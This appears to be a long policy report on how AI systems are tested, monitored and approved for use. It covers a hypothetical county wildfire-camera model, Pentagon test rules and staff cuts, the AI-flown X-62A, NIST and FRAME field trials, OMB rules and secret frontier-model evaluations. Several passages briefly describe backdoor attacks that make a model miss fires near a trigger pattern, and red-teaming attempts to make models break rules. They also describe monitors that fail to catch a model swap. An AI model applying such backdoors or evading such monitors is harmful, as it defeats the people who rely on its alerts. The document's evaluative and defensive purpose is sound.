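The trial is much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. With 8 successes in 12, a 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 39% to 86%. Each fire needs a crew, a safe site and suitable weather, so the county can't run hundreds. It also can't repeat the busy hour with only one thing changed, so if the dispatchers respond to more fires in the second week, the cause could be practice, quieter evenings or chance.

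Military testers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and recommends simulating the rest and checking the simulator's predictions statistically against physical tests. If simulated and live results agree where testers can compare them, a few expensive live trials can therefore support many cheap simulated ones, including trials of agents in simulated environments.

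### Accuracy lost at a new site

The collapsed-lung example from the Institute for Progress resembles an experiment by Wu and colleagues in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021). They trained models of the kind that regulators had approved, using chest X-rays from hospitals in Maryland, California and Massachusetts. The models did substantially worse on X-rays from hospitals not included in their training data. Wu and colleagues also examined the public records of 130 medical AI devices that US regulators had approved. For 126 of them, the developers had reported only retrospective studies, which use data that had already been collected. Few buyers could therefore have seen evidence from a trial in actual use.

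Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC (the ranking score used for backdoor detectors) was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

About 34% of the X-rays from one of the training hospitals showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A model could therefore score well by recognizing the hospital, which the researchers found a network could do almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The original test was blind in that the model had never seen those patients, but a model could still score well on it by using a shortcut that was useless elsewhere.

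Changes in weather and equipment can also make a model less accurate. The National Academies warned the Air Force in 2023 that a model trained without data from below-freezing weather would be inaccurate in the cold. They also described slower changes, such as dirt on a sensor, a changing landscape in satellite images or an update to a camera's software.

Before involving any dispatchers, the county could look for such problems by running the model silently on its own cameras for a month, storing the alerts and having someone review them. This would measure the false-alarm rate in the county's own weather at little risk, but it wouldn't test how dispatchers respond. Technical scores also may not reflect how well a system performs in operation, which is why CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises military testers to keep revising their metrics.

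### What the Pentagon's manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to conduct operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It distinguishes test data that developers and testers share from an independent set that testers withhold from developers. The independent set must represent operational conditions, include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers should also measure how closely the test data match the operating environment, which addresses the weakness the pneumonia study exposed.

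The manual then requires testers to examine the model inside the complete system. A developer may compress a model to fit the computer on a vehicle, for example, so the fielded version may perform differently from the one in the laboratory. Tests must also cover the operators. Among other things, testers assess:

- how often the system does its assigned task correctly, and how often it does something unintended
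- whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves the conditions it can handle
- whether they notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm
- whether the instructions and support they receive are adequate

Some of this evidence is subjective. DOT&E's annual report says that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. In the county's trial, a dispatcher could respond correctly to every alert and still report that the alerts made the phones harder to manage, so the county would need both the response results and the dispatchers' reports.

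The manual focuses on models that learn from labeled examples, the most mature area for testing. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. This leaves out language-model agents and many AI systems that control vehicles, so a program fielding one has to work out its own approach to testing.

DOT&E plans to overhaul the department's test manuals and greatly reduce the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This could answer the National Academies' 2023 objection that the old sequence doesn't suit software that developers keep retraining. Users would see a system earlier, when faults are cheaper to correct. But the withheld dataset becomes more important when the stages merge, because if developers and operational testers share all their data, a good result may again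 reflect familiarity with the test.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. The memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. According to *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026), the office went from 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30.

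Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The positions listed in the report add up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the testing office regained some of what it had lost. Its cyber assessment program went from 10 positions to 5 and back to 9, while land warfare went from 19 to 4 and then only to 5. The office oversaw 265 weapons programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

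GAO reports that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. This is good evidence of strain on the office, but it doesn't show that any particular faulty system reached troops. An undocumented fault would be hard to find afterwards.

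Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. In August 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They asked the department to restore the reports and reverse the cuts.

The office in charge of AI across the department, then the CDAO, also lost standing. It reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved it under the research and engineering chief, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. That month, the office for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

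The department wants to adopt AI faster. Its January 2026 strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and a new board can waive testing rules that the law does not require. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) welcome the removal of outdated barriers but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They also expect hasty testing to slow adoption eventually, because operators will avoid systems whose failures nobody has identified. A month could be enough to rerun existing automated tests on a new model, but it leaves little time to recruit and train users, run a trial and correct the problems found.

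### An AI-flown fighter jet

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. AI agents flew it in practice dogfights under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. The trial is unusually well documented for a military AI test, although the combat results are not public.

The AI agents began in simulation, where they won all five fights against human pilots, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). They had not yet learned to follow training rules or avoid maneuvers that would break the aircraft, so their scores would have been little evidence of how an agent would perform when it had to obey such limits.

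Real flights began in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flights that month, against simulated opponents. DARPA found no major problems, but the flights differed in some ways from the simulations. For two weeks in September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive maneuvers to build confidence in flight safety, then moved to offensive ones. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour.

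Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored the systems and switched between agents, and they could disconnect the AI. Automatic "safety trips" also take control from experimental software when the aircraft approaches set limits. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team had left these protections unchanged. As a result, he said, each test carried no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight, even though the agents were "completely unproven".

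The program made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Officials declined to say how often the AI won. They said they aimed to show that they could test AI agents safely in the air, and the results support that claim.

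The 21 flights don't establish that the agents themselves are safe. Even if they had all been independent trials of one agent without a single intervention, the true rate of interventions could have been as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. In fact, the team flew several agents and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. Rapid changes are valuable in developmental testing, which this mostly was, but they leave few flights of any one version. The people on board were test pilots, so the trial also gives little evidence about how an ordinary squadron would use the system.

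A later trial, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), tested safety software that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set limits. In September 2024, human pilots flew the X-62A and tried to break those limits. The software passed all 14 planned tests. Using human pilots avoided the risk of an unpredictable AI agent, but an agent might approach the limits in ways the pilots did not try.

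The early dogfights also lacked several features of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents or contested environments. The Air Force addressed the first gap in April 2026, when its test school used an infrared sensor pod to help the AI find another aircraft, Kohler reported in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed training jet over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. This total includes only completed intercepts, so it does not show the success rate.

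In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights by an AI agent in one of several other F-16s that the Air Force had converted into test aircraft. More repeated trials may follow, because a group of similar aircraft would let testers fly one version of an agent many times and see whether results vary between jets.

### Civilian trials with ordinary users

Most civilian agencies have no equivalent of a test pilot school. In 2024, NIST launched a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in which it tried out a test design these agencies could use. Testers examine an application in three ways. In model testing, they check whether the application can do what its developer claims. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would, and testers study what happens.

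The pilot tested applications based on language models on low-risk tasks. One had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, another plan meals for people with particular diets, and a third give travel advice. The three methods can disagree. In the television task, for example, an application might answer questions about the series accurately and resist obvious attempts to extract the ending, yet reveal it to a fan who asks an innocent question about a character. NIST designed the pilot mainly to try out the method, so its results are a poor basis for choosing a product.

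Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA at NIST, is now working on a larger version outside government. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Its "testing sandbox" is a place for experiments, not a regulatory sandbox. It gives the same scenarios to a remote panel of thousands of people and to an automated script. The software records whether people use the AI's output, override it or go back to their old way of working. The panelists also describe what they did and where they got confused. Human reviewers and a language model then label both sets of records by the same scheme.

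Comparing scripted runs with panelist trials would show how much a scripted test misses. If a scripted run completes 90% of tasks, panelists complete 60% with the same system, and the records show that many panelists gave up after the second question, the designers know to examine that point in the task. Schwartz and Waters suggest a transport company could use such comparisons to decide which dispatching steps to automate and which need a person's review.

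The white paper presents a design but no trial results. Large panels would solve the problem of few repetitions but make the tests somewhat less realistic. Remote volunteers aren't the county's dispatchers, they face no real emergency, and FRAME protects volunteers by using substitute tasks for high-stakes risks. Panelists also report some of their own behavior, and they may not notice when they have relied too much on a machine. FRAME could therefore help the county compare products before a local trial, but could not replace it.

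The European Union's four testing and experimentation facilities, which cover manufacturing, health care, farming and cities, offer settings closer to real workplaces, such as fields and factory floors. A camera model like the county's would fit the facility for cities. The facilities serve the companies that bring products to them, so a buyer may have to ask the company for the results.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also sets conditions for real-world tests. A company that wants to test a high-risk system outside a regulatory sandbox must submit a plan to a national authority. The test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once for six more. Participants must generally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

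The Act counts systems for dispatching emergency services as high-risk, so the invented county's model would probably fall under these rules if the county were in Europe. A dispatcher can recall a crew sent to a false alarm, but nobody can reverse the delay if the model misses a fire, so the county would have to keep its existing ways of detecting fires running throughout the trial. This would protect the public but make the trial less like a future in which the county relies on the model.

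### What monitoring can detect

Conditions keep changing after a trial ends. The Pentagon's manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests. Software can easily detect some changes from the inputs alone. For example, it can detect that a camera's pictures have become darker or blurrier without anyone labeling the images. But detecting such a change doesn't show whether the model now makes more mistakes.

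The number of alerts is also easy to record but harder to interpret. In the earlier calculation for 10,000 camera images, the model sent 90 true alerts and 198 false ones. If true alerts later fell to 60 and false ones rose to 228, the total would still be 288 and would look normal.

If dispatchers recorded whether each alert was right, the county would see the share of true alerts fall from 31% to 21%. But a month with fewer fires could cause the same fall. To tell whether that was the cause, the county has to know how many fires the model missed, and the dispatchers' records would not include those fires because they produced no alerts.

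Nobody knows the correct answer for most of the cases a fielded system handles, a problem called missing ground truth. The county could review a random sample of the 9,712 images without an alert, but only 10 of those images show a missed event. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one of the 10 on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Even if the number of missed events doubled, the county probably could not detect the increase from one sample.

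Emergency calls provide another check. If residents phoned in 50 fires that a camera could see and the model sent alerts for 40 of them, the county might estimate a detection rate of 80%. But people tend to report large fires in busy places, which may also be easier for the model to detect. In that case, the estimate would be too high. Fires that both the model and callers missed would not appear in the records.

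ShotSpotter uses microphones and software to detect possible gunshots, and the company's staff review the sounds before alerting the police. In a 2024 audit, New York City's comptroller examined what officers found when they responded to the alerts. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 to be unfounded (5%), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%).

An unconfirmed alert might have been a firework, or a shot that left no casing, victim or witness. The share of correct alerts could therefore have been anywhere from 13% to 95%. The records still show that most responses produced no confirmed shooting, and a city can use that to judge whether the responses are worth the officers' time, even without knowing how accurate the microphones are. The alerts alone can't show how many shootings the system missed.

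A tester can create some ground truth. The county could feed the model a fixed set of recorded fires every month, mixed into the live images, and count how many it detects. This would reveal a faulty software update or a broken connection, but not whether the model misses a new kind of smoke that the recordings lack. Occasional test fires would also check the cameras and the dispatchers.

The monitoring software needs testing too. The National Academies recommend simulating a backdoor attack that makes a model fail and checking that the monitor detects the change. The county could run a similar test during a supervised exercise by secretly replacing the model with a copy that misses fires near yellow squares. A monitor that checks only picture quality and the number of alerts would probably not detect the swap.

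Detecting a problem is useful only if someone can act on it. The manual tells testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system and the ability to return to an earlier version. If the system suddenly detected fewer of the recorded fires after an update, the county would have good reason to restore the previous version that day. If false alarms rose gradually during winter, it would more likely need new local images and another trial, because the previous version may have the same fault.

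## How test results enter the decision to field a system

A tester can report that the invented county's camera model missed 10% of the events in a blind test, but other officials normally decide whether to buy it. They usually know more about things the tester didn't measure, such as how many fires go unnoticed now, how many crews are free at night and how soon the fire season starts. They will also have to answer for the outcome.

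Separating testing from the decision to buy also protects the findings from being softened. An official who wants the system running by June might describe a 10% miss rate as "broadly meeting the requirement". A tester with no stake in the purchase can write that the test did not show that the system met the requirement. The official must then explain any decision to buy it anyway.

The official has more options than yes or no:

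- reject the system or send it back to the vendor
- restrict it to conditions for which the evidence is good, such as certain cameras
- field it as advice to a person who makes the decision
- field it in stages, extending its use only if each stage goes well
- field it until a set date, after which it needs new evidence

### What the county's results support

The blind test did not show that the model meets the county's requirement of detecting at least 90 of every 100 fires. The interval for its miss rate, about 7% to 14%, supports the weaker claim that the model detects at least 85 of every 100 fires in images like those in the test. The county can reasonably lower its requirement to 85 if that is enough for the intended use, but not just so that the model passes.

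A model that misses one fire in ten can't replace emergency calls and watchtowers, but it could still be useful alongside them. Crews arrive sooner when the model detects a fire before anyone phones, and the county still learns about the fires it misses from calls and watchtowers. This argument fails if the county later closes the watchtowers to pay for the model.

In tests, attacks reduced detection to 44%, and a better attack might reduce it further. The county therefore shouldn't rely on the model where someone has a strong motive to hide a fire, such as at the fuel depot. Elsewhere, a successful attack that hides a fire leaves the county about as well off as it would be without the model, provided it has kept its other ways of detecting fires. An attack that causes false alerts is worse in one respect, because it draws crews away from real fires. The county hasn't measured that risk,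 so it might limit how many crews it sends when an alert is the only evidence of a fire.

The explanations are harder to judge because, in the experiment, they made dispatchers more likely to accept both correct and wrong alerts. Acceptance rose from 85% to 95% for correct alerts and from 40% to 60% for wrong ones. The table applies those rates to the 288 alerts from 10,000 of the county's images, counting each image as a separate event.

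| How the county uses the alerts | Real events reached (of 90) | Trips to false alarms (of 198) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher decides, no explanation shown | 76.5 | 79.2 |
| Dispatcher decides, explanation shown | 85.5 | 118.8 |
| A crew goes to every alert | 90 | 198 |

When dispatchers see explanations, crews reach 9 more events but make 39.6 more wasted trips, or 4.4 for each extra event. Sending a crew to every alert reaches another 4.5 events, with 17.6 more wasted trips for each. The county had decided that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. By that standard, it should show the explanations, even though they make dispatchers accept more wrong alerts.

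A shortage of crews could reverse this. Crews would make about 156 trips without explanations and 204 with them, so a county that could manage only 160 trips would have to leave the explanations out. The acceptance rates are also uncertain, because half the alerts in the experiment were wrong, compared with 69% on the county's cameras, and dispatchers who see more false alerts may become more skeptical.

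Together, the results support using the model as an additional source of alerts, with dispatchers deciding whether to send crews and the existing methods still in place. They rule out relying on the model alone to monitor any site. In the operational trial, dispatchers sent crews to 8 of 12 test fires, which is a reason to start with a few cameras and fix the alert screen before adding more.

Having a system advise a person instead of acting on its own is a safeguard only if that person has time to judge the advice. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the county bought the model to employ fewer dispatchers, those who remained would have less time to judge its advice, and the purchase would be harder to defend.

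### What US civilian agencies have to do

A federal agency with the same model would have to follow M-25-21, a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced a Biden-era memo, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. M-25-21 was still in force in December 2025, when OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to check freely licensed language models against its requirements.

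The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that safety-critical functions of emergency services belong in this category. An agency can't escape the rules merely by having a person oversee the system. Before it uses high-impact AI, it must take these steps:

1. It tests the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and plans how to reduce the risks.
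2. It writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on the public.
3. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and records any concerns.
4. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs.

OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, preferably those responsible for the work the AI supports. These officials know the job and can decide quickly, but they may also be the most eager for the new tool.

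The memo sets no pass mark. An agency must have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", and must stop if it can't properly reduce the risks, but the agency itself judges whether either condition is met. A poor test score therefore doesn't automatically block a system, and a mediocre system with a complete file and a signature may comply. The agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't follow the procedure, so at least on paper, a missing impact assessment blocks even an accurate system.

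The memo also leaves much of the testing to the agency. It lists deliberate manipulation among the sources of risk but doesn't specifically require attack tests. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may query it and observe its answers, or send the vendor evaluation data and receive the results. The second method gives the vendor the test questions. Elsewhere, OMB encourages agencies to make sure vendors don't train on test data, so an agency that sends out its data would need new data for the next test.

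The memo exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The exemption makes it easier to field a system in stages, but the first stage can begin with little evidence, and the memo sets no maximum length for a pilot.

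### Waivers and exemptions

A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and its justification, where the law allows.

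Agencies treat this power differently. The National Archives permits waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiration date.

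That criticism is strongest for DHS's own rules. The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so waiving one of OMB's minimum practices should still require annual certification and a public summary. But OMB's procedure doesn't obviously cover waivers of DHS's own bans.

An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. The memo presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the decision. However, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the federal personnel office said tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the tool works. If software ranks 2,000 applicants and an official reads only the top 50, the software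 has effectively rejected the other 1,950.

The same problem would arise with the county's model. A vendor could argue that the dispatcher's judgment, not the alert, is the principal basis for sending a crew. But when the model misses a fire, no dispatcher looks at the picture, so the model's output is the only basis for not sending one. OMB's memo mentions this kind of risk, describing AI that "silently declines to take an action".

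### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact uses complied. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when its reporters contacted 28 of them:

- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to the stage before deployment.
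- The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements.

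Several large departments, including DHS and Justice, had published no update. Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy was using one to excuse a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review.

The deadline had some effect, since agencies withdrew systems. But these were decisions about compliance. FedScoop's account includes no case in which an agency published a test score and said the score led it to stop, delay or restrict a system. The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew might have performed badly or lacked paperwork. The NASA and Environmental Protection Agency cases show that an unmet requirement didn't always stop a system by the deadline.

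A useful public record would state the requirement, the result, the decision and the reason for any difference between them. OMB's memo requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers, but not test results.

### Defense and other countries

OMB's memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its risk practices don't apply to intelligence agencies. The armed forces have their own test rules. Civilian guidance abroad includes the UK's cross-government *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* and *Statement 28* of Australia's technical standard, which covers safety and reliability tests. Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit mainly for companies, in 2022.

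| Rules | What is mandatory | Who decides on use | Does failing a test block use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defense | Operational tests of systems under central oversight, with some data withheld from developers | Officials outside the test office | Not automatically |
| UK framework | Nothing by itself; departments adapt a shared baseline | Senior responsible owners and governance boards | They judge the evidence |
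| Australia, Statement 28 | Tests of computing load, safety and reliability | Not specified in the statement | The statement sets no pass mark |
| Singapore, AI Verify | Nothing; use is voluntary | The organization that owns the system | No |

US law requires a major weapons program to complete operational testing before full-rate production. The Pentagon's test office reports on whether the weapon is effective, but other officials can proceed despite a bad report. A new board can waive some testing rules, which gives those officials even more freedom.

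A network of government testers published a trial version of the British framework in June 2025. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office, explains that teams choose test modules according to the type of system and the risk. The framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", but it says that no system should go into use without adequate testing and that high-risk systems may need an external audit first.

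Its most useful advice for a buyer is to write down performance targets at the start of a project, such as the highest acceptable error rate. If the county had recorded its 90% target and the reason for it before the blind test, everyone could see whether a new argument or the test result later led it to accept 85%.

Australia's standard says agencies "must" test how a system handles harmful inputs, faults and extreme conditions, but Statement 28 says only that they "should" mount deliberate attacks, including backdoors and poisoned data. An agency could therefore complete every compulsory test in the statement without finding out that an attacker can cut the model's detection rate to 44%.

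### Test methods or pass marks

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet, and some specialists think this is right. In 2025, the Office of International Nuclear Security, part of the National Nuclear Security Administration, asked 15 experts from US national laboratories what it should do about AI. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) summarizes a questionnaire and two discussions held that August.

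The experts gave high priority to problems like the invented county's, where cameras and software that watch for trouble produce too many false alarms. They wanted the office to develop test methods and realistic scenarios that partner countries could use themselves, not to certify products or compare large numbers of vendors. One said the office needed to do some testing, but "not in a way that produces a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things".

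The experts' caution has a legal basis, because each country's authority sets its nuclear security requirements. Sites also differ in layout, guards and likely intruders. The experts still saw a need for common procedures. One of them had tested commercial video software against simulated break-ins at a fenced perimeter and found that comparing products' detection and false-alarm rates required a carefully designed method.

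The survey is small, and some of the experts answered as a group for their laboratory, so it contains fewer than 15 independent opinions. All the experts came from the American laboratories that would probably do much of the work. The survey is better evidence of how these specialists think than of what foreign partners or plant operators need.

Beyond the individual recommendations, Baweja and colleagues propose an integrated test bed for cameras, video analysis, access controls and other security systems. Foreign partners could visit it to learn test methods. American companies developing new reactors could test equipment there, and regulators could use it to examine AI systems in license applications. It would evaluate selected systems "in a standardized manner", which would inevitably produce comparable scores. The office would then have to decide whether to publish them, and buyers might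 treat a published list as the approved-product list that the experts didn't want.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes the opposite case. It recommends that the Defense Department adopt a standard framework of shared tasks and metrics. With common scores, an agency can compare products, track progress and see where every available model is weak. A small county can't build its own test bed, so a score from someone else's may be the only independent evidence it gets. A fixed pass mark also prevents an official under pressure from quietly lowering the standard.

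Common scores and common pass marks have different weaknesses, however. Suppose the county compares its model, which misses 10% of events and raises false alarms on 2% of other images, with a second invented model that misses 25% but raises false alarms on only 0.1%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cost per image depends on how common events are:

| Share of images with an event | First model | Second model |
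|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0298 | 0.0260 |
| 3% | 0.0494 | 0.0760 |

The second model is better for a quiet county, and the first is better for a busy one. A national rule that no model may miss more than 10% of events would prevent the quiet county from choosing the second model. Publishing both error rates from the same test would help both counties, and each could set its own threshold beforehand. A minimum standard still makes sense for failures that no buyer should accept, such as an agent sending medical records to an unapproved address.

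### When the evidence expires

OMB's memo requires agencies to schedule periodic reassessments and to reassess a system after a "significant modification", defined as a change to the AI or its conditions of use that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A major change of purpose counts, even if the software stays the same.

That definition matters because agencies have also been ordered to share their models. Bowman told FedScoop that one part of DHS may adopt a model that another part built, tested and reviewed for a different mission. Suppose a parks department wanted to use the county's fire model to detect illegal campfires. The old test would be nearly useless because it measured detection of large fires near roads, and someone at the parks department would have to notice the mismatch.

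The county could write the conditions for a new test into its approval:

- The vendor changes the model, or the county changes the cameras.
- The model enters its first winter, if the earlier images contained no snow.
- The number of recorded fires it detects in the monthly check falls.
- Twelve months pass.

The monthly check can have a strict limit because the same software should normally give the same answers to the same recordings. If the model detected 180 of 200 recorded fires in March and 174 of them in April, something has changed, but a difference of six between two different sets of 200 fires could easily be chance.

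An expiration date has little force unless the county also decides what happens when it passes, because the alerts may continue while everyone waits for a new test. The county could return the model to silent operation, with no alerts to dispatchers, until the new test is done.

If test results expire with each new version, frequent updates require a lot of testing time. If the vendor released six versions a year and each test took three weeks, the county would spend 18 weeks a year testing. It could keep running the old version during each test, but that would be unsafe if the update fixed a security flaw. In that case, the county might install the update after a short check and complete the full test afterwards.

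### Public scores and secret thresholds

NIST publishes the scores from its AITE tests. By contrast, President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are powerful enough to count as "covered".

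Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a worrying test result cannot by itself block a release under this scheme. The government can share its assessment and try to persuade the developer to wait.

The administration finished the framework for this cooperation in the summer but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would receive the details. An NSA official who discussed the program in August did not name those companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

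Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, for reasons set out in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the White House, in a letter of October 30, withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework itself.

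The government cited three exemptions for the framework: classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications. The Next Web had reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Either that report was wrong or incomplete, or the government has since treated at least part of the framework as classified.

Governments have good security reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer could train a model on published questions or adjust it to score just below a published threshold. Hacking tests may contain unpatched flaws in real software, and detailed results could show a hostile government which models are worth stealing. Companies would also be less willing to hand over unreleased models if their trade secrets might become public.

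These reasons apply less well to the rules of the process. Telling the public who makes the determination, what a company agrees to and how it can dispute a result would not reveal any test questions. The order already includes some of this information. Disclosing the rest might reveal something sensitive, but outsiders can't judge that from a complete refusal.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The paper proposes that government-funded research centers cleared for secret work act as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would add time and cost, but it would allow scrutiny without publication. Because the centers would still depend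 on government funding, they would be more independent of the developers than of the agencies whose work they checked.

The independence of CAISSI, NIST's AI center, is also in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department. The report doesn't establish that anyone changed a test result. But when the tests and scores are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the tester's finding reached the decision-maker unchanged.
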